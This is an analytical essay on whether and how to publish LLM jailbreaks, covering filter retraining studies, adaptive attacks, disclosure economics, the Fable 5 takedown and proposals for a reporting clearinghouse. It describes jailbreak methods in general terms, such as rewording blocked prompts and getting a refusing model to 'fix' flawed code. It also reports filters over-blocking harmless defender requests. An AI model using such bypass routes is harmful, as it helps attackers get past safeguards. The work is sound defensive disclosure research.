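Defenders can learn from the same jailbreaks that attackers copy. Publishing a jailbreak is most likely to help defenders if many attackers already know it and the developer can fix the weakness quickly. It is most likely to help attackers if nobody can fix the weakness, or if the developer could have learned about it privately.

### How do defenders use old jailbreaks?

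Developers can use published jailbreaks most directly in safety training, but retraining a leading model is slow and expensive. According to *JailbreaksOverTime*, a model's safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. Developers can update a separate filter much more often.

Old jailbreaks also make good regression tests, which are checks that programmers rerun after every change to make sure an old fault hasn't come back. A developer that reruns its old attacks before each release can notice when one becomes more effective, as the persuasion attack did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

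Developers can train and test filters without public jailbreaks. Anthropic generated training examples for the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) from written rules about what to allow and block, so it can cover a new threat by changing the rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later versions on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Small developers and academic groups rarely have private material like this, so they rely more on public collections.

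### Can a filter keep up with new jailbreaks?

A filter trained on this month's jailbreaks will probably miss a larger share of next year's. *JailbreaksOverTime* measures how quickly detection worsens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated between February and December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from the JailbreakChat website, and most of the others came from the collection by Shen and colleagues.

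The researchers knew how many votes each JailbreakChat prompt had received over time, but not how often people used it, so they simulated two types of user. Novices choose each prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Experienced users favor prompts that are gaining votes quickly.

If one prompt has 900 net votes and gains 10 a day, while another has 100 and gains 30 a day, a novice would choose the first 90% of the time and an experienced user would choose the second 75% of the time. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day, each with an equal chance of being a novice's choice or an experienced user's, and added a different harmful request to each.

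They then trained a small Llama model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks. Without retraining, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They compared this fixed filter with two they retrained every week. One learned from its own verdicts on the past week's requests, and the other learned from the correct answers, which in practice would require people to label every request. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each filter missed over the whole test, at two rates of false alarms on ordinary requests.

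| Filter | Missed, with 1% false alarms | Missed, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own verdicts | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on correct answers | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The filter retrained on its own labels did as well as the one given correct labels, so the defender needed no further human labelling after the first month. It did worse when it started with only one week of labelled data, missing 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% for the filter given correct labels. A labelled public collection could help a small developer get past this first stage.

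The test was easier than real use. The 3,000 JailbreakChat samples came from only 76 templates, so each template appeared about 39 times on average. In later weeks, most of the filter's inputs used templates that had appeared before. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter or change their prompts to avoid it.

Ordinary requests are also far more common in real traffic than in this dataset, where about one request in six was a jailbreak. If a service received a million requests a day, including 100 jailbreaks, the filter would flag about 1,000 harmless requests at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, along with nearly all the jailbreaks. If it were then trained on its own labels, about 10 in 11 of the new examples labeled as jailbreaks would be harmless. Self-training might therefore work less well on a real service.

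The self-taught filter also did poorly on attacks from two automated methods that were new to it, catching only 14% of the successful jailbreaks from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN.

The researchers built a second system, called active monitoring, to find such attacks by their effects. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. The system caught 79% of the successful GCG jailbreaks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones. It can only act after the model has produced a harmful answer, so it is better for discovering new jailbreaks than for blocking their first use.

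### How much can a defender learn from one example?

A developer that discovers a new jailbreak may need very few examples to block similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave defenders one successful example from each of six attack methods. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations on each example, applying the same approach to different harmful requests. The researchers compared five ways of using these variations, and training a filter on them worked best.

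The retrained filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new prompts from the same six methods, averaged over three target models. On altered versions of the methods, which the filter had not seen, it cut the rate more than 15-fold. It blocked slightly more harmless requests than before.

Most of this improvement came from the variations. When the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test. With 1,000 variations per method, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Defenders can benefit from a warm start too, because they can generate a large set of training examples from a single seed.

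The altered versions were a limited test, however. The researchers chose them in advance, so nobody studied the updated filter to find a way around it. The harmful requests also came from AdvBench, which contains many near-copies, so those in the test may have closely resembled those in the training examples, even though the researchers kept the two sets separate.

Peng and colleagues say this approach would work only if the developer finds the jailbreak before attackers can do much with it, and then updates the filter quickly. Each successful misuse also has to do fairly little harm, because blocking the jailbreak the next day is too late if a single answer is enough to cause a disaster.

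These results only partly support publishing jailbreaks. They show that defenders can make very good use of a new jailbreak, but that a developer needs only a few examples, which someone could send privately. Publication helps defenders most when the developer would not otherwise hear about the jailbreak, or when it also works on models from other developers who would not receive the private report.

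### Why can a good score against a collection mislead?

Defences that do well against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The originally reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero.

Cunningham and colleagues used both kinds of test. They first compared designs with little effort by running them on about 7,000 saved exchanges. One promising design was a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the saved attacks. They then asked people to attack complete systems and offered a reward for finding universal jailbreaks.

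Each tester tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
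| One filter that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap filter that sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system had the lowest vulnerability rate after more than 1,700 hours of testing, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But its lead over the previous system could easily be due to chance. If both were equally hard to break, testers would have found an average of about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none almost half the time.

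Even live testing can make a system look more secure than it is. Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts on the third system in the table and found no jailbreak that made it answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Saved jailbreaks are better for finding bad defences than for proving that one is good. A developer who tries old attacks can find a real weakness with little effort, but a new attack may still succeed even if every old one fails.

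### When does publishing knowledge favour defence?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a general way to decide whether publishing research will increase or reduce misuse. It followed a debate about whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, an early text generator. Many who favoured openness had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the vendor time to fix them.

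Publication does little for attackers who would have found the information anyway or can't use it, and little for defenders who already knew about the problem or have no good fix. Even a good fix may be slow or expensive to deliver to everyone who needs it.

Software does well by these standards. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. By contrast, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys in 2003, the only complete fix was to replace the lock system, building by building.

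Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI research is closer to the example of the locks. They describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud relied on the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no vendor can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and would do so more often than in computer security.

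Jailbreaks fall somewhere between easy and hard to fix. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install it. But the filter may not remove the underlying weakness. After OpenAI blocked the best-known ChatGPT jailbreak prompts in 2023, light rewording made them partly effective again.

Publication most helps attackers who can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and inexperienced attackers with automated tools are probably in it. Publishing ready-to-use code helps less skilled attackers, while publishing a new insight is more useful to experts who couldn't quite have reached it alone.

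Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because another team would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a basis for individual decisions, because every team could use it to justify publishing. They suggest asking what the whole field should do. A general practice of publishing new jailbreaks immediately could add a lot to what attackers have, even though one more copy of a famous 2023 prompt adds almost nothing.

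### How often do others find the same weakness?

Keeping a weakness secret protects people only if attackers don't find it independently. The best evidence on rediscovery comes from software. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied 2,679 flaws in four widely used products and found that at least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 3.5% for the OpenSSL encryption library, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for the Android operating system.

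More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. But researchers have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is available, and attackers may never report one, so the true rediscovery rates are probably higher. Some records are also incomplete. Two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but the project's website credits only one.

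Flaws that people keep secret can last much longer. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, collected over 14 years. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. About a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In any one year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.

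Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that this dataset is small and may be unusual. The dataset also records when a flaw became public, which could be long after a rival found it and kept it secret. The difference between 5.7% and 12.7% may partly reflect difficulty, since a team that collects exploits probably keeps flaws that are harder to find than the ones people routinely report.

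Jailbreaks are likely to vary in the same way. Many people could think of a simple cover story, as the attackers in the Talos logs may have done. Far fewer attackers are likely to discover a universal jailbreak for a well-defended system independently, because finding one can take experts hours or days.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used data from 11 million computers to study 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of different malicious files using the flaws rose by up to 100,000-fold.

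The number of those files doesn't measure the number of victims, and some were probably repackaged copies of the same attack. But Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging alone could explain such a large increase. They think criminals widely reused attacks that had already worked.

Attackers can keep using a published software flaw because many people are slow to install fixes. Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quotes a finding from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the first two years after its disclosure. A developer that hosts its own model can avoid most of this delay, so publishing a jailbreak for a hosted model should be less risky than publishing a software flaw, provided the fix works.

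### How quickly must a developer fix a published jailbreak?

Suppose 100 people would misuse a certain jailbreak if they knew it, and 30 of them already know it. The developer doesn't know about it, and it will keep working for 12 months unless someone tells them. One attacker who can use it for one month counts as one attacker-month.

| Decision | Attackers who can use it | Months until it stops working | Attacker-months |
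|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it secret | 30 | 12 | 360 |
| Publish it, with a fix after two months | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Publish it, with a fix after six months | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| Report it privately, with a fix after two months | 30 | 2 | 60 |

Publication gives the jailbreak to 70 more attackers but takes it away from all 100 sooner. If $k$ of $N$ attackers already know it and it would otherwise last $T$ months, publishing reduces misuse only if the fix takes less than

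$$t^{*} = \frac{kT}{N} = \frac{30 \times 12}{100} = 3.6 \text{ months}$$

A private report is better than either alternative here, because it brings a fix without informing more attackers. Publication could still do better if the developer ignored private reports, but it would have to make the fix more than 3.3 times as fast (100 attackers divided by 30). For example, if a private report led to a fix after seven months, the 30 attackers would have 210 attacker-months of use, slightly more than the 200 that would result from publication and a two-month fix.

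The break-even time depends heavily on how many attackers already know the jailbreak. If only five do, secrecy results in 60 attacker-months, and the developer has about 18 days to fix it after publication. If only one does, the developer has less than four days. The case for publishing is therefore weakest for original jailbreaks that few people could have found.

The rediscovery rates for software can't simply replace the 30% in this example. A rate of 12.7% means that about one flaw in eight was also found by at least one other party, not that 12.7% of attackers know any particular flaw.

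The calculation also assumes that everyone who reads about the jailbreak can use it. If only half of the 70 new attackers could, a total of 65 people would be able to use it after publication, and the break-even time would rise to about 5.5 months. The attackers' skill matters too, because a month of use by a capable group could do more harm than a year of use by a novice.

An incomplete fix can have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer blocks the published wording after two months, but 20 of the 100 attackers reword it and continue for the remaining ten months. They add 200 attacker-months of misuse to the original 200, which makes publication worse than secrecy. With this two-month fix, publication reduces misuse only if fewer than 16 attackers can keep adapting the jailbreak.

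### Why are open-weight models different?

The developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies that attackers already have. In the example, if the jailbreak were published, 100 attackers could use it for the full 12 months, or 1,200 attacker-months, compared with 360 if it stayed secret. There is no break-even time, because each further month adds 70 attacker-months to the difference.

A private report wouldn't help with existing copies either. The developer could use it to protect its next model, and companies that offer the current model through their own servers could use it to add filters. Publication would reach more of those companies, but also the attackers who run the model themselves.

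The harm from publication may still be small if attackers can easily remove the model's tendency to refuse. Suppose 95 of the 100 attackers can already do this or know an equally good jailbreak. Total misuse is then 1,140 attacker-months if the jailbreak stays secret and 1,200 if it is published, an increase of about 5%. The larger danger may be to other systems, because a jailbreak published for an open model might also work on a closed one.

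### Do attackers save their best jailbreaks?

Public collections may leave out the strongest jailbreaks because attackers want to keep them secret. The July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some attackers may not even be using them, because using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and a future model might do more valuable work for the attacker. If attackers are holding back their best jailbreaks, tests and observed attacks would make current safeguards look stronger than they are.

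The essay treats this as a choice about when to use a jailbreak once. Suppose the chance that it still works halves every $h$ months, which is its half-life. Suppose also that models' abilities double every $\tau$ months, and that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. It would then be worth twice as much after one doubling and three times as much after two. The expected value of waiting $\Delta$ months is

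$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

The first part falls over time and the second rises. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the best delay:

$$\Delta^{*} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2} - \tau\right)$$

For $\tau$, the essay uses 4.3 months, based on how quickly the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling in measurements by METR, an AI evaluation group. The best delay then depends on how long the jailbreak is likely to last:

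| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value, compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | almost none | about the same |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 22% higher |
| 12 months | 13 months | 90% higher |

According to the formula, an attacker should use a jailbreak immediately if its half-life is below about three months. Replays suggest that well-known prompts can stop working within a version or two, but a secret technique that attackers adapt to each new model might last much longer. The essay mentions an estimate that secret software flaws have a median life of about five years. If jailbreaks had a half-life that long, the optimal wait under the formula would be almost seven years, which is implausible given how quickly models change.

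Assuming that jailbreaks have a steady half-life is also a simplification. Tests by Chu and colleagues suggested that jailbreaks weaken when the developer makes changes, rather than simply with age. An attacker might therefore gain little by hurrying between updates, though a new version could stop the jailbreak from working overnight.

The model also assumes that the attacker can use the jailbreak only once. A real attacker might use it quietly now and still have it for later. The attacks on undisclosed software flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied mostly followed this pattern, affecting few computers for months. Waiting to use a jailbreak makes sense only if even limited use carries a high risk of exposing it.

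Attackers may also have reasons to act sooner that are not included in the formula, such as the risk that they will be arrested, run out of money or lose interest. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, but the attacker also has a 50% chance every six months of becoming unable or unwilling to use it. The combined half-life is four months, and the best delay falls from 13 months to about a month and a half.

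There is little direct evidence that attackers are keeping jailbreaks secret, and such evidence would be hard to find. The methods in the Talos logs are simple, but this doesn't rule out secret jailbreaks, because careful attackers are less likely to expose their records. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it doesn't identify any.

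If attackers are waiting, defensive research could give them less reason to wait. Suppose researchers find and report similar jailbreaks often enough to cut the half-life from 12 months to six. An attacker following the formula would then wait 4.4 months instead of 13, and would use the jailbreak on a less capable model. This benefit comes from developers learning about the weakness and fixing it, so researchers could achieve much of it by reporting privately.

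## How should jailbreak data be published?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can publish the exact prompt, the technique behind it, the software that found it, a record of the models it works on, or only a success rate. Some of these help attackers far more than others. The researcher also has to decide whom to tell first. In June 2026, one company mentioned a jailbreak to the US government, and a leading model ended up offline for nearly three weeks as a result.

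### What do researchers release now?

Anyone can download all of JailbreakDB, but most of its prompts add little to what an attacker could already find. PromptSecurity-Eval, Hong and colleagues' record of which attacks worked on which models, is smaller but could help an attacker more.

FAR.AI published more about its results than about its attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* names the models, gives the number and price of the universal jailbreaks for each, and describes the types of technique. It includes two shortened transcripts without the jailbreaks, and FAR.AI sent the full versions privately to the companies affected. An attacker would gain more from the prompts than from general descriptions, but a customer comparing models doesn't need the prompts. From the counts alone, the customer can see that expert search found ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok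 4.5, but that Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

AISI told OpenAI about its universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI reproduced those specific attacks and took measures against them. OpenAI disclosed in its safety report that AISI had found them. The public learned that the safeguards had failed but didn't get a prompt to copy. But this leaves the developer largely in control of what outsiders learn about the fix.

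Bug bounties are more restrictive. OpenAI and Anthropic run them for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed, and that OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

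Other organisations publish results but keep the prompts private. 0DIN, a company with its own catalogue of jailbreaks, tests each new model against everything in the catalogue that has worked before. It announced that 11 of its jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5, but that number alone doesn't show whether any of them gave access to something dangerous.

Researchers can also publish a seed without realising it, because a prompt written to produce data for safety research may work as a jailbreak after minor changes.

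### Why did Claude Fable 5 go offline?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters meant to block dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations for defensive work, uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Soon after the release, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to SecurityWeek.

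Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

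Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. Anthropic needed permission to offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

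The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new filter to block Amazon's technique.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a designer of early bug bounty programmes, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of the paper. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

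Moussouris argued that this was not a real bypass, because defenders need a model that can find, fix and test flaws. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter urging the government to lift the controls (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). They pointed out that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in the same way.

In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

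The White House disagreed. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were less powerful than Mythos.

The two sides were partly judging different things. Officials were concerned about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was judging what this jailbreak had obtained. A small bypass can be a sign that a larger one exists, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that thousands of hours of testing before the release had found no universal jailbreak.

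Anthropic also sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. In the detective example, a cautious shop might block every question about a novel's ending, including whether the detective survives. A reader who gets an answer to that question has bypassed the filter without learning the murderer's name. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as this kind of bypass.

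The evidence on the specific finding favours Anthropic, although the company had an obvious interest in the result and chose the outside reviewer. Its first statement may also have slightly understated the jailbreak, since it described the flaws as minor and previously known and omitted the code that showed how to exploit one. The planted flaws in Moussouris's account were new, so Fable 5 could not have just been reproducing them from its training data.

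The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for acting. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The prediction was half right, because the new filter almost always blocks the reported technique but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. After Fable 5's return, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

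### What did the case do to incentives?

The government's response did not match the severity of the jailbreak. Fable 5 went offline over a narrow jailbreak, yet OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July after AISI had found universal jailbreaks for it. AISI had reported those privately before the release, while OpenAI still had time to respond. A researcher could reasonably conclude that who they tell about a jailbreak, and when, matters more than what they found.

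Researchers might respond to that in opposite ways. Someone frustrated with a slow developer has seen the US government respond to a call within a day. Someone who depends on the model for their work now has a reason to keep quiet. Herrera and Nolan report that some Amazon employees joked their company had "snitched", while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5. A company might also gain from reporting a weakness in a competitor's model to the government instead of to the competitor.

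Public claims of a jailbreak carry a similar risk. CyberScoop reports that officials were alarmed both by Amazon's findings and by another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. If a jailbreaker announces a success but withholds the prompt, attackers can't copy the jailbreak and outsiders can't judge how serious it is. A private report with the full prompt gives the developer much more information and causes less alarm.

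If developers can lose a product over any jailbreak, they have reason to discourage reports, because each report they invite would be evidence against them. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* argues that no regulator could apply such a standard of perfect resistance consistently, because every leading model has jailbreaks.

Export rules have interfered with disclosure before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added limits on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered researchers reporting software flaws. Luta Security recounts that Moussouris was part of the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. A law against sharing jailbreaks could easily be too broad in the same way, because a warning to a developer contains the same prompt an attacker would use.

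However, the case led Anthropic to open a better reporting channel. Anyone can now submit a cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic doesn't pay researchers for these reports, but they may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers contrasts this with Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks, which remains confidential, and suggests that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does.

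A reporting channel is useful only if the developer acts on the reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a researcher who told Anthropic about two jailbreaks, which the company marked as "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, the researcher tried one of them again with exactly the same prompts, and it worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not reply to emails about it. This is one person's account, reported second-hand. If it is accurate, finding the problem required the exact prompts, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to keep a copy.

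### Should publication make a jailbreak more severe?

The Fable 5 dispute would have been easier to settle if the two sides had agreed on how to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The level depends on the sum of four scores:

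- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Publication directly affects the last of these, discoverability. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero. Posting a secret jailbreak could therefore raise its severity immediately, without any change to the model. This scoring makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, and it gives the researcher a good reason to wait for a fix before publishing. But a developer could also use a low score to justify leaving a confidential jailbreak unfixed, even though someone else might find it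 independently.

The score for capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. A zero for capability gain puts the whole jailbreak at level 0.

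By this measure, Amazon's jailbreak would probably rank at or near the bottom, since weaker models could do the same work. The approach avoids panic over trivial findings, but if one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model will rank as less severe, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A developer can use the scale to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but not to judge whether the industry as a whole is becoming safer.

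The scale also doesn't specify who assigns the score. A developer scoring jailbreaks of its own models benefits from low scores, while the researcher who found a jailbreak may want a high one. AI Frontiers therefore recommends letting an independent expert hear appeals and publishing statistics on how often a company's leaders overrule that expert.

### What would a better reporting system look like?

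Most leading developers have no system for handling jailbreak reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to an essay in AI Frontiers. Rich Barton-Cooper of the research organisation MATS, who co-wrote the essay, emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 with evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

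Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. In their essay, Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI disagree, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support the claim that this can be done quickly. But in 2023, light rewording made blocked ChatGPT prompts work again, which supports Google's point that a quick fix may not remove the underlying weakness. A developer could reasonably block the reported jailbreak now and work on the weakness afterwards.

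Legal risk may also discourage disclosure. If a developer records that it knew about a jailbreak and someone later uses it to cause harm, a court could treat the record as evidence of negligence. Researchers also face risks, because developers' terms often forbid seeking harmful answers, even to report them.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) had already proposed three remedies for flaws in AI systems generally: standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to pass each report to everyone it affects.

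AI Frontiers makes similar proposals for jailbreaks. Developers would accept reports year-round and publish the criteria they use to grade them. Their non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set waiting period had passed. Researchers could also report their findings to governments and other affected companies. Developers would regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another and publish how much they share.

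In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports, grade them, tell every affected company at once and agree a date for publication. It would also publish statistics on how often researchers find jailbreaks and how long each developer takes to fix them.

Suppose a jailbreak works on models from four companies, and each company needs a month to fix it. If a confidentiality agreement allows the researcher to tell only one company, the other three stay exposed, and publishing after the first fix would let attackers use the jailbreak against them. If a clearinghouse told all four companies at once, all four models could be fixed after a month, and the researcher could then publish with much less risk.

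Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws, coordinated fixes between companies and arranged when to publish. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. FLARE-AI depends on developers, but they have no obligation to cooperate.

A clearinghouse would hold the best jailbreaks for many models in one place, so a thief or a dishonest employee could do more damage there than at any single developer. It could limit this risk by deleting prompts that no longer work and by giving each developer only the reports that affect its models. It would also need to set deadlines for fixes, since a developer could otherwise delay publication indefinitely.

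The proposal's authors would benefit from easier reporting and more credit, since both find jailbreaks and FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments. But their complaint that companies don't provide a usable reporting channel is easy to check against those companies' published rules.

### What does secrecy cost?

Withholding prompts makes it harder for others to check a result, such as a developer's report that a filter blocks 99% of attacks. Publishing the scoring criteria and a sample of scored answers, with the dangerous details removed, would solve part of this problem.

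Secrecy also protects companies with weak safeguards. Someone choosing between models needs to know that FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks for one and none for another. If these results were reported confidentially, customers and regulators couldn't make that comparison, and a company with poor results could ignore them. A public ranking would show attackers which model to try first, but many could find that out by sending the same request to several chatbots.

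Small developers and academic groups depend on public collections. If researchers stopped publishing prompts altogether, these teams would be testing against increasingly old attacks, while the largest companies continued to learn from new ones.

Researchers could avoid these drawbacks without posting working jailbreaks for everyone. They could give the full prompts to people who identify themselves, explain their purpose and agree not to pass them on. AI Frontiers suggests a version of this in which the clearinghouse securely hosts shared data that developers can use to train their filters. Such vetting would have to be quick and open to small groups to meet the third objection. It would also become less useful as more people gained access, because each new copy could leak.

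### What should researchers release?

Researchers should decide separately whether to publish each part of their data. Exact prompts lose most of their value to attackers once developers block them, but a search tool can produce new prompts for the next model. A record of successes can save an attacker many failed attempts, even though it contains no attack.

For unpublished jailbreaks of hosted models, the best default is to tell every affected developer privately and set a deadline. Publishing before a fix is easiest to defend when many attackers already know the jailbreak and the developer has ignored private reports. Open-weight models have no fix to wait for, so the decision to publish depends more on whether attackers can already get the same help and whether the jailbreak also works on hosted models.

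| What to release | What it offers attackers | What researchers lose without it | When to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | A ready-made attack until developers block it, and a seed to reword afterwards | The ability to repeat a test exactly or check that an old fix still works | When the prompt is already widely known, or every affected developer has a fix that also stops reworded versions; until then, share it only with developers and vetted testers |
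| Mechanisms | Ideas for new prompts that may get past filters trained on old wording, mainly for skilled attackers and automated tools | The ability to defend against a whole family of jailbreaks | In general terms once developers have had time to respond; in detail if the mechanism is already well known |
| Search tools | New jailbreaks for new models, with much less labour and skill | A common way to compare defences, and a way for small developers to test their own models | When the tool finds little that public tools would miss; otherwise, give access to vetted users |
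| Success records | A guide to what to try first on each model, especially for someone who already has the prompts | Evidence about which defences fail and how long jailbreaks last | When the models have been fixed or retired, or after grouping the results so that they don't identify the best attack |
| Aggregate results | A hint about which company's model is easiest to break | An independent check on developers' claims, and a way to follow progress | Almost always, with the date, judge and success threshold; delay briefly if the result would reveal a severe weakness that the developer has not yet had time to fix |
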